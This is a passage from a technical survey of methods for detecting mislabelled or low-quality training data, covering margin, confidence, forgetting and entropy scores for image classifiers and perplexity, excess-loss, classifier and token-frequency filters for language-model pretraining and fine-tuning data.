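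Some of this benefit comes from how people collected the images. The pairs with the strongest influence were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which a new collection of images would not share with the training set. But more than 80% of the pairs had a weaker influence, and most of those were pictures that looked alike but were not from the same series.

### Averaging the margin over training

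Training thousands of networks takes too much compute for routine data cleaning. Tracking each example through one or two training runs takes less, and it provides more information than auditing only the finished network.

The loss depends only on the probability of the assigned label, not on how the network divides the rest. With ten classes, a label with a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3 whether the network is undecided among all ten or gives one other class a probability of 0.9. The margin, which is the logit of the assigned label minus the largest other logit, distinguishes these cases. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so it is 0 for the undecided network and −2.2 for the one that is confident in another class.

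Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, average the margin over T epochs:

AUM(x, y) = (1/T) · Σₜ [z_y(t) − max over i ≠ y of z_i(t)],

where z_i(t) is the logit of class i after epoch t. Other tabbies keep raising the "cat" logit of the tabby labelled "dog", so its margin stays negative for most of training. A hairless cat gets less of this opposition, and its margin should turn positive sooner.

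Zero is not a safe threshold, however. With 40% label noise on CIFAR-100, up to 40% of the clean images had a negative average margin. Pleiss and colleagues find a threshold by planting examples that are certain to be mislabelled:

1. For a data set with N examples and c classes, relabel N/(c + 1) random examples as an extra class that does not exist.
2. Train until the first scheduled drop in the learning rate, which is before the network memorises much, and compute every example's average margin.
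3. Take the 99th percentile of the planted examples' average margins as the threshold.
4. Flag every other example at or below the threshold.
5. Repeat with a different planted set to judge the examples that carried the extra label.

They removed the flagged images from noisy data sets and trained a 32-layer network on the rest. These are the test errors with symmetric noise:

| Data set and noise rate | Plain training | Co-teaching | Flagged images removed | All wrong labels removed |
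|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 43.3% | 13.5% | 12.5% | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% | 83.4% | 80.7% | 45.6% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 50.4% | 35.9% | 34.5% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 62.5% | 39.8% | 38.7% | 39.0% |

On CIFAR-100, removing the flagged images worked slightly better than removing exactly the mislabelled ones. The method probably also discarded some of the ambiguous images in the original data. With the dataset's original labels, it removed 13% of the images and lowered the error from 33.0% to 31.8%, while random removal raised it. A cross-validation method removed 27% and raised the error to 38.2%. These results suggest that filtering by average margin keeps most of the useful hard images. However, average test error is a weak check on this, because a network can do badly on a few rare subpopulations without raising the average much.

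The planted class fails when wrong labels follow a pattern. With 40% of each class mislabelled as one other class, the method's test error on CIFAR-10 was 41.3%, close to the 43.7% of plain training. The margins of a network at the optimum explain this. Planting takes a random eleventh of the examples in a ten-class data set, which leaves these margins:

| Example | 40% symmetric noise | 40% pair noise |
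|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.79 | 0.41 |
| Mislabelled | −2.60 | −0.41 |
| Planted | −1.79 | −1.79 |

Under symmetric noise, the mislabelled examples fall below the planted ones, and the method flags them. Under pair noise, they lie well above the planted examples, so the method misses most of them. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that planted examples designed for pair noise might give a better threshold.

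### Confidence and variability

A change in the network's opinion during training may also be informative. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, describe each example by two numbers. Its confidence μ is the average probability of its label over E epochs, and its variability σ is the standard deviation of that probability:

μ = (1/E) · Σₑ pₑ, σ = √[(1/E) · Σₑ (pₑ − μ)²]

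If a network assigns an example's label probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10 over four epochs, the example has a confidence (mean probability) of 0.075 and a variability (standard deviation) of 0.025. An example with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.8 has a confidence of 0.5 and a variability of 0.31. Most examples have high confidence and low variability, and are easy to learn. Examples with high variability are ambiguous, and those with low confidence and low variability are hard to learn.

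Swayamdipta and colleagues expected the hard-to-learn group to contain the labelling errors. They flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 commonsense puzzles in which a model fills a gap in a sentence, and fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa again. A simple classifier using only confidence then separated flipped from unflipped examples perfectly. But they had flipped labels only on easy examples, so the test did not include the harder task of telling mislabelled examples from rare correct ones.

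They then applied the classifier to the original labels. It flagged 31 puzzles in WinoGrande and about 15,000 of 500,000 examples in SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels. They judged 67% of the flagged examples in WinoGrande and 76% of those in SNLI to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% and 4% of the unflagged examples. About a quarter to a third of the flagged examples were therefore sound.

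Hard-to-learn examples are also useful for training. A model trained on the hardest-to-learn third of WinoGrande answered 77.9% of the validation puzzles correctly, compared with 73.3% for a model trained on a random third and 79.7% for one trained on all the data. On a separate set of similar puzzles, it scored 87.2%, compared with 86.0% for the model trained on all the data. WinoGrande has few wrong labels, so most of its low-confidence examples are difficult rather than mislabelled. Deleting them without inspection would remove some of the most useful data.

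### How much data an example needs

The consistency score measures how easily a network can predict an example's label from other data. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) define it in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*. For a training set of n examples that leaves out (x, y), let

C_n(x, y) = P(network trained on those n examples predicts y for x).

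The consistency score averages C_n over different training-set sizes n. Jiang and colleagues trained 2,000 networks at each of nine sizes, from 10% to 90% of the data. C_n is also the term in the memorisation score for networks trained without the example, so the memorisation score is usually close to 1 − C_n.

Networks trained on a tenth of the data can usually classify an ordinary chair, but they may need nearly all of it to classify an ornate throne. For the lowest-ranked images, the probability of predicting the given label stays low even with 90% of the data and sometimes falls below random guessing, because more data strengthens the patterns that contradict the label. This suggests that more data should help networks predict the label of a rare correct example, because the training set will include more similar examples, but should make a wrong label harder to predict. Averaging over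 training set sizes discards this difference.

The effect of the average is visible on SVHN, a set of house-number digits. Removing the images with the lowest scores improved accuracy at first, but accuracy fell once about 10,000 had been removed. Mislabelled images were mostly at the bottom of the ranking, with rare correct ones just above them. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer wrong labels, removing the lowest-scoring images was no better than removing random ones.

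A single training run gives a good approximation of the consistency score. The average probability the network gives an example's label over epochs, which dataset cartography calls confidence, had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with that score. Jiang and colleagues gave 25% of the CIFAR-10 images random labels, then flagged the quarter of images with the lowest average. Over 95% of the flagged images were ones they had corrupted.

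Other measures of difficulty also mix mislabelled examples with rare correct ones. Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker (2022), in *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients*, measure how much the gradient of a class's logit with respect to each pixel varies between saved copies of the network. Images with unusual angles, cluttered backgrounds or blur scored high. Scores also differed significantly between images with shuffled and unshuffled labels. A high score is a good reason to inspect an image, but it doesn't show whether the label is wrong or the image is just unusual.

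### Forgetting after training on new data

The average margin and the confidence both follow an example while the network trains on it, so its own influence on the weights mixes with the influence of the others. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, separate the two by removing the example partway through:

1. Split the training set at random into two halves, A and B.
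2. Train a network on A until it predicts every label in A, including the wrong ones.
3. Continue training the same network on B alone, with the same settings.
4. For each example in A, record the first epoch after which the network never again predicts its label. This is its second-split forgetting time.

After training on half A, the network classifies the mislabelled tabby as a dog. Half B contains many tabbies labelled "cat", and training on them soon changes the prediction to "cat". B may contain no hairless cats, and training on other animals has little effect on the features that identify one, so the network continues to classify a hairless cat from A correctly for longer. Complex examples are hard because their group takes more data or a more complicated rule to learn. B contains many examples from the same group with the same labels, so training on B reinforces what the network learnt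 from A.

Maini and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier with far more weights than examples, where the means of the input groups are at right angles to one another. A contains one mislabelled, one rare and one complex example, and B contains no mislabelled or rare ones. With high probability, for a period during training on B, the classifier gives the true label for the mislabelled example and still gives the right answer for the rare one. If training on B continues indefinitely, the classifier forgets the rare example too, because its final weights depend only on B, but it remembers the complex one. The forgetting time is therefore useful only within a certain period.

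They tested each kind of difficulty separately with a small convolutional network:

- For mislabelled examples, they gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 images wrong labels. The network had learnt many of these as early as clean images, but it forgot them much faster.
- For complex examples, they mixed CIFAR-10 photographs with MNIST digits and mislabelled 10% of both. The network learnt many clean photographs as slowly as the mislabelled images, but seldom forgot them.
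- For rare examples, they grouped the CIFAR-100 classes into 20 broad ones, each made of five subclasses with 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images. The network learnt small subclasses later, but the forgetting time had little relation to subclass size.

The next table gives the separation AUC for detecting wrong labels at 10% noise. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette | MNIST |
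|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch when learnt | 0.740 | 0.700 | 0.834 | 0.973 |
| Share of epochs with a correct prediction | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.912 | 0.998 |
| Average confidence | 0.947 | 0.860 | 0.786 | 0.965 |
| Times forgotten during the first run | 0.580 | 0.300 | 0.781 | 0.377 |
| Second-split forgetting time | 0.938 | 0.865 | 0.931 | 0.997 |
| Learning and forgetting times combined | 0.958 | 0.926 | 0.957 | 0.998 |

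Maini and colleagues report 0.94 on CIFAR-10 for their score, the forgetting time, against 0.58 to 0.90 for the scores from the first run. That range leaves out average confidence, which did slightly better than the forgetting time. On CIFAR-100, the share of epochs with a correct prediction also did better. The forgetting time detects random errors about as well as the best scores from a single run, but it needs a second run.

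Removing the examples that a network forgets first has an advantage over removing those it learns last, because the clean examples removed by mistake are less useful. On CIFAR-10, removing the images learnt last eventually hurt accuracy more than removing random images, presumably because many of the late-learnt images were rare and useful. Removing the images forgotten first raised accuracy when labels were noisy, and did less harm than random removal on clean data.

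The method also worked on text. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT on one half of a set of film-review sentences, then on the other. They list ten sentences that it had forgotten by the third epoch on the second half, all of them mislabelled. One of them, "The bottom line is the piece works brilliantly", was marked as negative.

Correct examples can also be among the first that a network forgets. In a test with only horses and airplanes, these included horses against a blue sky and airplanes against green backgrounds. The network had apparently learnt to use the background as a clue, and training on the second half of the data reinforced that habit, so it forgot these images as it would forget mislabelled ones. A hairless cat that the network confuses with a small dog would have the same problem. The horse and airplane images are useful because they could teach the network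 not to rely on the background, so a person should look at early-forgotten examples before deleting them.

The learning rate for the second half also matters. If it is very low, the network can learn B without forgetting anything from A, and if it is very high, the network forgets everything. The rate from the first run worked in these experiments.

### Entropy and agreement with the label

This distinction is important in medical imaging, because a benign mole can look like an early melanoma. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, tracked the entropy of a network's predictions on photographs of skin lesions. Entropy fell steadily during training for correctly labelled moles, but stayed high on average for moles labelled with another diagnosis.

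Individual images were harder to tell apart. The entropy curve of a hard but correctly labelled mole was nearly identical to that of a mole mislabelled "melanoma". Because entropy does not depend on the assigned label, it can be the same for an odd-looking mole and for a typical mole whose wrong label the network is starting to fit.

Li and colleagues therefore give the entropy a sign, which is positive in epochs when the network's most probable class is the assigned label and negative otherwise. Their score, the signed entropy integral, is the sum of these signed values over all epochs. Suppose the entropy is 0.6 for both moles in each of ten epochs, so that without signs both total 6.0. If the most probable class for the correctly labelled mole differs from its label in the first four epochs and matches it from then on, the signed sum is 6 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.6 = 1.2. If the most probable class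 for the mislabelled mole differs from its label in all ten, the sum is −6.0.

In a two-class problem, if a network assigns 99% probability to the class that contradicts the label, the entropy is only 0.06, so that epoch adds −0.06 to the sum. If it assigns 60%, the epoch adds −0.67. The score therefore treats a less confident prediction against the label as stronger evidence that the label is wrong, whereas the margin does the opposite. The method works if the network stays uncertain about mislabelled examples for most of training, as it did on average in these data sets.

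Li and colleagues tested it on 10,015 skin images in seven diagnoses, with wrong labels drawn mostly from diagnoses that a reference network confuses. They report F1 scores for finding the wrong labels. Flagging every image would already give an F1 score of 2η/(1 + η) at a noise rate of η, which the last row of the table shows:

| Method | 10% noise | 30% noise | 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed entropy, all epochs | 47.8% | 67.3% | 79.9% |
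| Signed entropy, last epoch only | 35.7% | 52.0% | 63.2% |
| Unsigned entropy, all epochs | 35.3% | 50.5% | 63.7% |
| Average margin with a planted class | 43.0% | 66.0% | 71.4% |
| Two Gaussians fitted to the losses | 31.2% | 42.1% | 59.1% |
| Flagging every image | 18.2% | 46.2% | 66.7% |

Both the sign and the sum over epochs helped a good deal. At 50% noise, unsigned entropy and the mixture fitted to the losses both did worse than flagging every example. The signed sum also scored highest on chest X-rays labelled from written reports (83.6%, against 80.3% for the average margin) and on the human labels of CIFAR-100N (81.4% against 74.5%).

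These figures count all mistakes together, so they do not show how many of the wrongly flagged images were hard moles. The score also assumes each image has one right label, and Li and colleagues leave disagreements between doctors to future work.

### Random seeds and architectures

A score from one training run partly reflects chance, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, measured this by training the same small network 40 times on CIFAR-10. They computed several scores, including the average loss and a probability-based version of the average margin. Scores generally varied more between runs for hard examples than for easy ones, which is a problem because a cleaning method has to decide which hard examples are mislabelled.

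The ranking still varied after averaging over five runs. Between two such averages, the median image moved 1,500 to 5,000 places in the ranking of 50,000 (3% to 10% of the data set). When Kwok and colleagues split the data into an easier and a harder half, 5% to 20% of the images switched halves.

*Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) reports similar instability on CIFAR-100 in the error norm that Paul and colleagues used to prune data sets and in a measure of how much the label's probability fluctuates between epochs. Li and Ni averaged each score over two seeds, then estimated its reliability within each class, meaning the share of the differences between images that would reappear with new seeds. Some estimates were close to zero or slightly negative. If the noise is independent between runs, averaging K runs divides its variance by K, so averaging ten runs, as Paul and colleagues did,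 leaves a tenth of the variance.

Averaging over epochs also makes the ranking of examples more consistent across networks. Pleiss and colleagues compared rankings from residual and densely connected networks of different depths on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise. The average margin had a rank correlation above 0.98 between every pair of networks. The training loss and the margin from a single epoch had correlations of about 0.75, and the loss on held-out data about 0.40. Two networks that ranked every mislabelled image as more suspect than every clean one, but ordered the images at random within each group, would already have a correlation of 0.72. The training loss is hardly more consistent than that, whereas the average margin also orders the images within each group in nearly the same way across networks.

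Other scores that use the whole run vary in how well they repeat:

| Score | Correlation between seeds | Correlation between architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence and variability (WinoGrande) | 0.75 or higher | |
| Consistency score (CIFAR-10) | | above 0.91 |
| Epoch when learnt | 0.52 | |
| Second-split forgetting time | 0.81 | 0.63 |

The correlation between architectures in forgetting time rises to 0.85 among the images that the networks forget first, which are the ones someone would remove. The figure for the consistency score comes from convolutional networks, which are fairly similar to each other. Feldman and Zhang found that memorisation scores also agreed well between architectures, but agreed less when the networks differed more in accuracy.

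Kwok and colleagues found that changing the architecture produced statistically significant changes in difficulty for many individual images. The scores of eight images were enough to tell reliably whether a network was a VGG or a ResNet. They also found that one underlying dimension of difficulty explained most of the variation among the scores they compared, and that the remaining variation was independent between scores. Combining several such scores would therefore do little to stabilise a ranking. Cleaning a dataset with one network may also remove images that would have been easy for another.

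## Loss and perplexity as quality scores for language-model data

A language model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, so the next token serves as the label, and most training text has no annotator labels that could be wrong. A document of 500 tokens has 500 losses, which people who filter text usually average into one score.

Language models also see their data less often than image classifiers, which may train on each image for 100 epochs or more. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model sees most documents once or a few times. The filtering has to happen before the main model trains, so the score usually comes from a separate reference model. If that model has not trained on the documents it scores, the score is an out-of-sample loss, and memorisation matters much less than it does for classifiers. The harder problem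 is that garbage and text containing something the reference model has not learnt can both be difficult to predict.

### Perplexity

Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average loss per token. Suppose a reference model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8. The losses are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 0.22, their average is 1.15, and the perplexity is e^1.15 = 3.2. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens.

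Averaging loss over tokens hides single errors. If one false word adds 10 to the total loss of a 500-token article, the average loss rises by 0.02 and the perplexity by 2%. Perplexity varies much more than that between ordinary articles, so it cannot identify a well-written article with a wrong date.

Text with very low perplexity is often repetitive. When a page repeats the same menu twenty times, the model predicts the later copies almost perfectly, and a probability of 0.99 per token gives a perplexity of 1.01. Licence texts and cookie notices also score low, because the reference model's training data includes them from many other sites.

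Very high perplexity can be a sign of broken text, but also of rare knowledge. *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives texts in minority languages and technical papers with unusual terms as examples of valuable data that a filter may discard. Meaningless text does not always have high perplexity. If each digit is one token, a model that recognises a string of random digits has a perplexity of about 10 on it, which is no higher than on much ordinary prose.

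Some people therefore remove the examples with the lowest and highest perplexity. In *SynthCoder*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models for code completion after dropping the 5% of examples with the lowest perplexity, which the model could probably produce already, and the 5% with the highest, where they expected more errors. They measured perplexity with the model they were about to fine-tune, so each model had its own training set.

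### Which part to keep

Builders of earlier text collections mostly removed documents with high perplexity, which they treated as a sign of unnatural language, using Wikipedia as the reference domain. In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared this approach with others on 7.6 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, after cleaning the text with rule-based filters. They split the text into pieces of 2,048 tokens and kept the 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. They then trained a new model with 124 million weights on each selection and measured its perplexity on test pages from the same archive.

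Keeping the lowest-perplexity text worked worst. Keeping the middle half, as ranked by a reference model with 52 billion parameters, worked best and improved test perplexity by 0.97% over training on everything. Keeping the middle 30% improved it by almost as much, 0.80%. Smaller reference models ranked the text less well. Random selection did about as well as two other scores, the error norm that Paul and colleagues used to prune image data and a measure of how much of a text a model can recite.

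These gains are small. When Marion and colleagues trained larger models, with 1.5 billion weights, the models trained on a random subset sometimes did better than those trained on the full data set, though models trained on text from the middle of the perplexity range did better than both.

Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, found larger gains with a much smaller reference model of 125 million weights. They selected data for models with 1 and 3 billion weights and tested them on 33 question-answering tasks, with scores rescaled so that 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. They used two text collections. The Pile combines 22 sources, and only 16% of it comes from general web pages, while 81% of Dolma comes from Common Crawl. After trying several settings, they kept the highest-perplexity half of the Pile and the middle half of Dolma:

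| Data and model | Average score, all data | Average score, selected half | Symbolic problems, all data | Symbolic problems, selected half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile, 1 billion weights | 13.7 | 15.6 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Pile, 3 billion weights | 18.6 | 20.7 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| Dolma, 1 billion weights | 13.8 | 15.4 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Dolma, 3 billion weights | 19.2 | 19.8 | 4.4 | 3.3 |

The average score rose in all four cases, and the models trained on selected data reached the baseline's final score in 1.14 to 1.45 times fewer steps. The score on symbolic problems, such as arithmetic, fell in all four.

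The two studies differ partly in how they measured success. Ankner and colleagues found that selection worsened test perplexity on the Pile from 7.83 to 8.51 but improved the question-answering score. The filter would have failed by Marion and colleagues' measure, test perplexity. That measure favours models trained on unselected data, because a model trained on part of a distribution will predict the whole distribution less well.

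The make-up of the data probably explains the rest. Most of the Pile comes from curated sources, so its high-perplexity half presumably contains little garbage and a lot of difficult text. High-perplexity web pages include more garbage, which would favour keeping the middle of the range, and both studies did best with the middle on web data. Ankner and colleagues warn that the best setting for one collection may lower performance on another. Someone with a new collection therefore has to train several models to find which part to keep, which uses some of the computing time that pruning saves.

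The benefit on web data also shrank with longer training. When Ankner and colleagues trained the smaller model on five times as many tokens, the gain on Dolma fell from 1.5 points to 0.8, but the gain on the Pile hardly changed.

### Excess loss for single tokens

A document's average loss mixes useful and useless tokens. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, tracked the loss on about 320,000 tokens while a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical web pages. The loss fell noticeably on only 26% of the tokens, stayed low on 51%, stayed high on 11% and rose on 12%.

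Their method trains a reference model on a small, carefully chosen collection and then scores every token during the main model's training:

excess loss = loss under the current model − loss under the reference model

The subtraction is the same as in the reducible holdout loss, but the reference model has learnt from better text instead of more text of the same kind. The main model still reads the whole document, but only the tokens with the highest excess loss in each batch contribute to the gradient. Lin and colleagues kept 60% of the tokens for the model with 1.1 billion weights and 70% for one with 7 billion. Here are some made-up values for a reference model trained on mathematics:

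| Token | Loss under the current model | Loss under the reference model | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2x" after "the derivative of x² is" | 2.5 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| "of" after "the derivative" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Part of a random session code | 9.0 | 9.1 | −0.1 |
| The result of a football match | 3.0 | 3.4 | −0.4 |

Ranking by loss alone would put the session code first, while ranking by excess loss puts "2x" first. Excess loss puts the football result last, even though nothing is wrong with it, because the reference model has learnt nothing about football. Excess loss therefore measures how much a token resembles the chosen collection as well as how clean it is.

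Selecting tokens this way raised average accuracy on nine mathematics tests from 21.6% to 38.1% for the smaller model and from 55.8% to 66.2% for the larger one. The reference model had trained on half a billion tokens of mathematics, some curated by people and some written by GPT models. When Lin and colleagues instead trained the reference model on the same web pages as the main model, and selected tokens using its loss and its uncertainty, average accuracy on six of the tests rose from 21.5% to only 24.8%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from training the reference model on good mathematics, and a little from avoiding noise.

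### Classifiers as likelihood ratios

Many pretraining pipelines filter documents with a classifier instead of a loss. The classifier learns to tell a small set of good documents from ordinary web pages, and the pipeline keeps the pages that look most like the good set. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, 2026) point out that the best possible classifier ranks a document x by the ratio p_good(x)/p_web(x), where p_good and p_web are its probabilities under the two collections.

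The logarithm of this ratio is the document's total loss under a model of web pages minus its total loss under a model of the good set, so an ideal classifier ranks documents by a form of excess loss. It can rank documents highly that are rare even in the good set. If one type of page makes up 3 in a million good documents and 1 in a million web pages, its ratio is 3. A type that makes up 8 in a million of both has a ratio of 1 and ranks lower, although it is more common in the good set.

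Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million weights on pages selected with varying strictness and tested them on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. With most of the good sets, stricter selection raised accuracy. Loss on the good set usually fell at first and then rose, and with two of the good sets the strictest selections left it higher than training on unfiltered pages did. When they divided one good set into ten parts by classifier score, stricter selection steadily lowered the loss on the highest-scoring part but sharply raised it on the lowest-scoring part. Loss on reputable text can therefore be as misleading a measure of training-data quality as test perplexity was for Ankner and colleagues.

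They also propose a test of whether selected data are cleaner. Clean data are easier to learn from, so a model trained on them should have a lower loss on dirty text than a model trained on the dirty text. Deliberately corrupted mixtures pass this test, but data selected by a classifier do not, which suggests that the classifier mostly detects style and subject matter.

*Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* selects documents by comparing many existing language models, without training a new one. It chooses documents on which lower loss is strongly correlated with better benchmark results across the models, so it also avoids judging a text by the level of its loss. If the models that answer science questions best also have the lowest losses on chemistry pages, but not on recipes, the method selects the chemistry pages.

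### Counting tokens instead of running a model

Seo and colleagues object that perplexity is slow to compute and unreliable for text unlike the reference model's training data. Their filter uses only token frequencies across the whole collection. For each block of 512 tokens, it computes the mean of the tokens' log frequencies and the standard deviation of the frequencies themselves. It then discards the blocks furthest from the median on either measure until half the data remain.

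Suppose that common words such as "the" each make up 5% of all tokens (log frequency −3.0) and words such as "phone" each make up 0.01% (log frequency −9.2). A normal text with equal shares of both has a mean log frequency of −6.1, and its token frequencies have a standard deviation of about 0.025. A bare list of nouns has a mean of −9.2 and a page of line breaks might have a mean of −3.0, but both have a standard deviation of nearly zero, and the filter discards them.

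Seo and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 3 billion selected tokens from Dolma, using the same rescaled scores as Ankner and colleagues on 20 tasks:

| Filter | Time to filter | Average score | Common sense | Symbolic problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.8 | 0.4 | 13.2 |
| Middle half by perplexity | 216 GPU hours | 8.2 | 11.9 | 7.9 |
| Token frequencies | 15 minutes | 9.2 | 11.3 | 11.1 |

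All three models are weak, so differences of a point may not hold for larger models. The evidence of damage to symbolic problem solving is stronger because Ankner and colleagues also found it. Code and mathematics make up a small part of Dolma and do not look like ordinary prose, so filters tend to remove them.

The frequency filter cannot detect bad grammar or nonsense, since shuffling the words in a block changes neither of its measures. Its good results suggest that much of the benefit of perplexity filtering comes from removing blocks with an odd mix of words, not from assessing how sentences fit together. At a 10% cut, nearly half of the blocks that perplexity filtering flagged were also outliers by mean frequency.

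Whether the filter flags a text depends on the rest of the collection. When Seo and colleagues added Chinese articles amounting to 1% of the English data, it flagged nearly all of them as outliers. When the share was above 20%, it flagged them no more often than chance. The researchers see this as an advantage because a model cannot learn a language from a few pages, but someone who wants to preserve a small language would see it as a defect.

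### How much junk pretraining tolerates

All these filters assume that a model trains better without the text they remove. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that this assumption fails for large models that train for long enough. They applied five standard filters, which kept between 2% and 50% of the text, to a random 670 million tokens of Common Crawl. They trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time on each version, then measured the average loss on three cleaner text collections.

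The smallest model, with 15 million weights, did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, however long it trained. For models with 330 million weights or more, the unfiltered text eventually gave better results than all five filtered versions, and this happened sooner in larger models.

The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so a run of 10 billion tokens repeats them about 700 times. The result therefore partly compares varied text of mixed quality with a small amount of good text repeated many times. Mohri and colleagues argue that people training the largest models face the same choice. The same filter keeps about 3.8 trillion tokens of the full archive, but a model with a trillion weights needs 20 trillion by the usual rule of 20 training tokens per weight.

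They also deliberately added junk, either random strings of letters or additional web pages with their words shuffled. Both kinds hurt small models. At 330 million weights, models trained with the shuffled pages ended up better than those trained without them, except when there was eight times as much shuffled text as original text. That run was still improving when it stopped. Shuffled pages still show which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris". As models grew, those trained with random strings performed closer to those trained on clean data.

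A large model can apparently detect junk text and keep what it learns from that text separate. It cannot detect junk at the start of a document, and the model trained on shuffled pages lost its advantage there.

With a billion-weight model, unfiltered text beat one of the filters only after about one pass through the 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion tokens, and ten through 10 billion. Extrapolating to the 240 trillion tokens of the full archive, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would do better at about 10^30 operations, some 2,000 times the figure they cite for the largest training runs. The estimate is rough because the archive is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample they tested. Filtering still helps when computing time is limited. Their main measure is also a loss on cleaner text, the kind of measure that gave misleading results in Nait Saada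 and colleagues' experiments.

Perplexity would be a poor way to find false statements, because a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one. Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if enough documents say so. To estimate how common such text is, they searched the archive for keywords from exam questions in four subjects and had a language model judge the documents. Supporting documents outnumbered contradicting ones by more than ten to one in every subject.

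### Noise that makes training diverge

Random tokens can also make training diverge. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, inserted random tokens into clean documents and trained each model 20 times with different random seeds. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for 600 steps. None of the runs without the noise diverged.

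With 55% noise, models diverged more often when the noise tokens came from a small set, and most often when the set had five tokens. Whether these tokens were common or rare in normal text made no difference. Inserting noise between the clean tokens did more harm than overwriting them. Deeper models diverged more easily, and one with 35 layers did so in 15% of its runs with only 5% noise. Making models wider had little effect.

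Perplexity would be a poor guide to this danger. Ordinary text with a loss of 2.6 per token has a perplexity of 13.5. Suppose noise drawn from five tokens is inserted until it makes up 55% of the text. A model that has learnt the noise distribution gives each noise token a probability of 0.55/5 = 0.11, so its loss is 2.2. If the noise does not otherwise make the clean tokens harder to predict, their loss rises by −log 0.45 = 0.8 to 3.4, because the model gives them only 45% of the probability it did before. The average loss is 0.55 × 2.2 + 0.45 × 3.4 = 2.7, a perplexity of about 15. If the noise came from all 200,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the perplexity would be above 5,000. A perplexity filter would therefore easily catch this less harmful noise but could miss the more harmful noise drawn from five tokens.

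Mohri and colleagues saw no such failures, even though up to eight ninths of their training data was junk. Their junk was in separate documents and used thousands of different words, while Zhang and colleagues mixed a few tokens into good documents. The learning rates and model depths also differed, so it is hard to say which factor matters most.

When a run diverges, the cause may be noisy data or a learning rate that is too high. Zhang and colleagues tell the two apart by the largest attention logit, the raw score that determines how strongly one token draws on another. At step 1,000, this value was above about 4,000 in runs that diverged because of the learning rate, whereas a value above about 1,800 was enough for divergence when the data were noisy. An engineer could use this to decide whether to lower the learning rate or clean the data.

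### Errors in fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning data are closer to labelled images, because each example pairs an input with a desired answer that can be wrong. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared the effects of wrong answers, typing errors in the inputs and grammatical errors in the inputs, each added to 20%, 30% or 40% of the examples. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama-2 to judge reviews, answer questions about a passage and translate from English to French.

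Wrong answers did by far the most damage. With 40% of the labels flipped, Qwen2's accuracy on reviews fell from 94.4% to 57.7%. Typing and grammatical errors changed the score by less than three points in 53 of the 54 settings, and sometimes improved it. The results for wrong answers are uneven, so single figures are unreliable. Llama-2's question-answering score fell from 85.7 to 52.2 with 30% wrong answers, but only to 73.9 with 40%.

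A perplexity filter applied to the whole example is poorly suited to finding wrong answers. Typing errors in a long passage raise its perplexity but do little harm, while a wrong answer taken from another example is fluent and only a few tokens long. To have a chance of revealing the error, the loss has to cover only the answer, given the input.

The pattern of the errors matters too, as it did for images. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) fine-tuned a model that chooses among named options, such as which department should handle a support ticket. A language model had written and labelled all 2,818 training examples. Replacing 10% of the labels with random wrong ones had no detectable effect, replacing 20% lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, and replacing 40% lowered it by 8.7. Changing 20% of the labels to the option the model most easily confuses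 with the right one lowered accuracy by 7.4 points. They ran each noisy setting only once.

Their test set gives a rough idea of how well a fine-tuned model's disagreement with a label reveals errors. A second language model disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels, which makes those labels suspect. The fine-tuned model disagreed with 40% of the suspect labels and 12% of the others. Since suspect labels are rare, they make up only about one in ten of the labels the fine-tuned model disagreed with, so deleting every example where it disagreed would mostly remove examples whose labels were not suspect.

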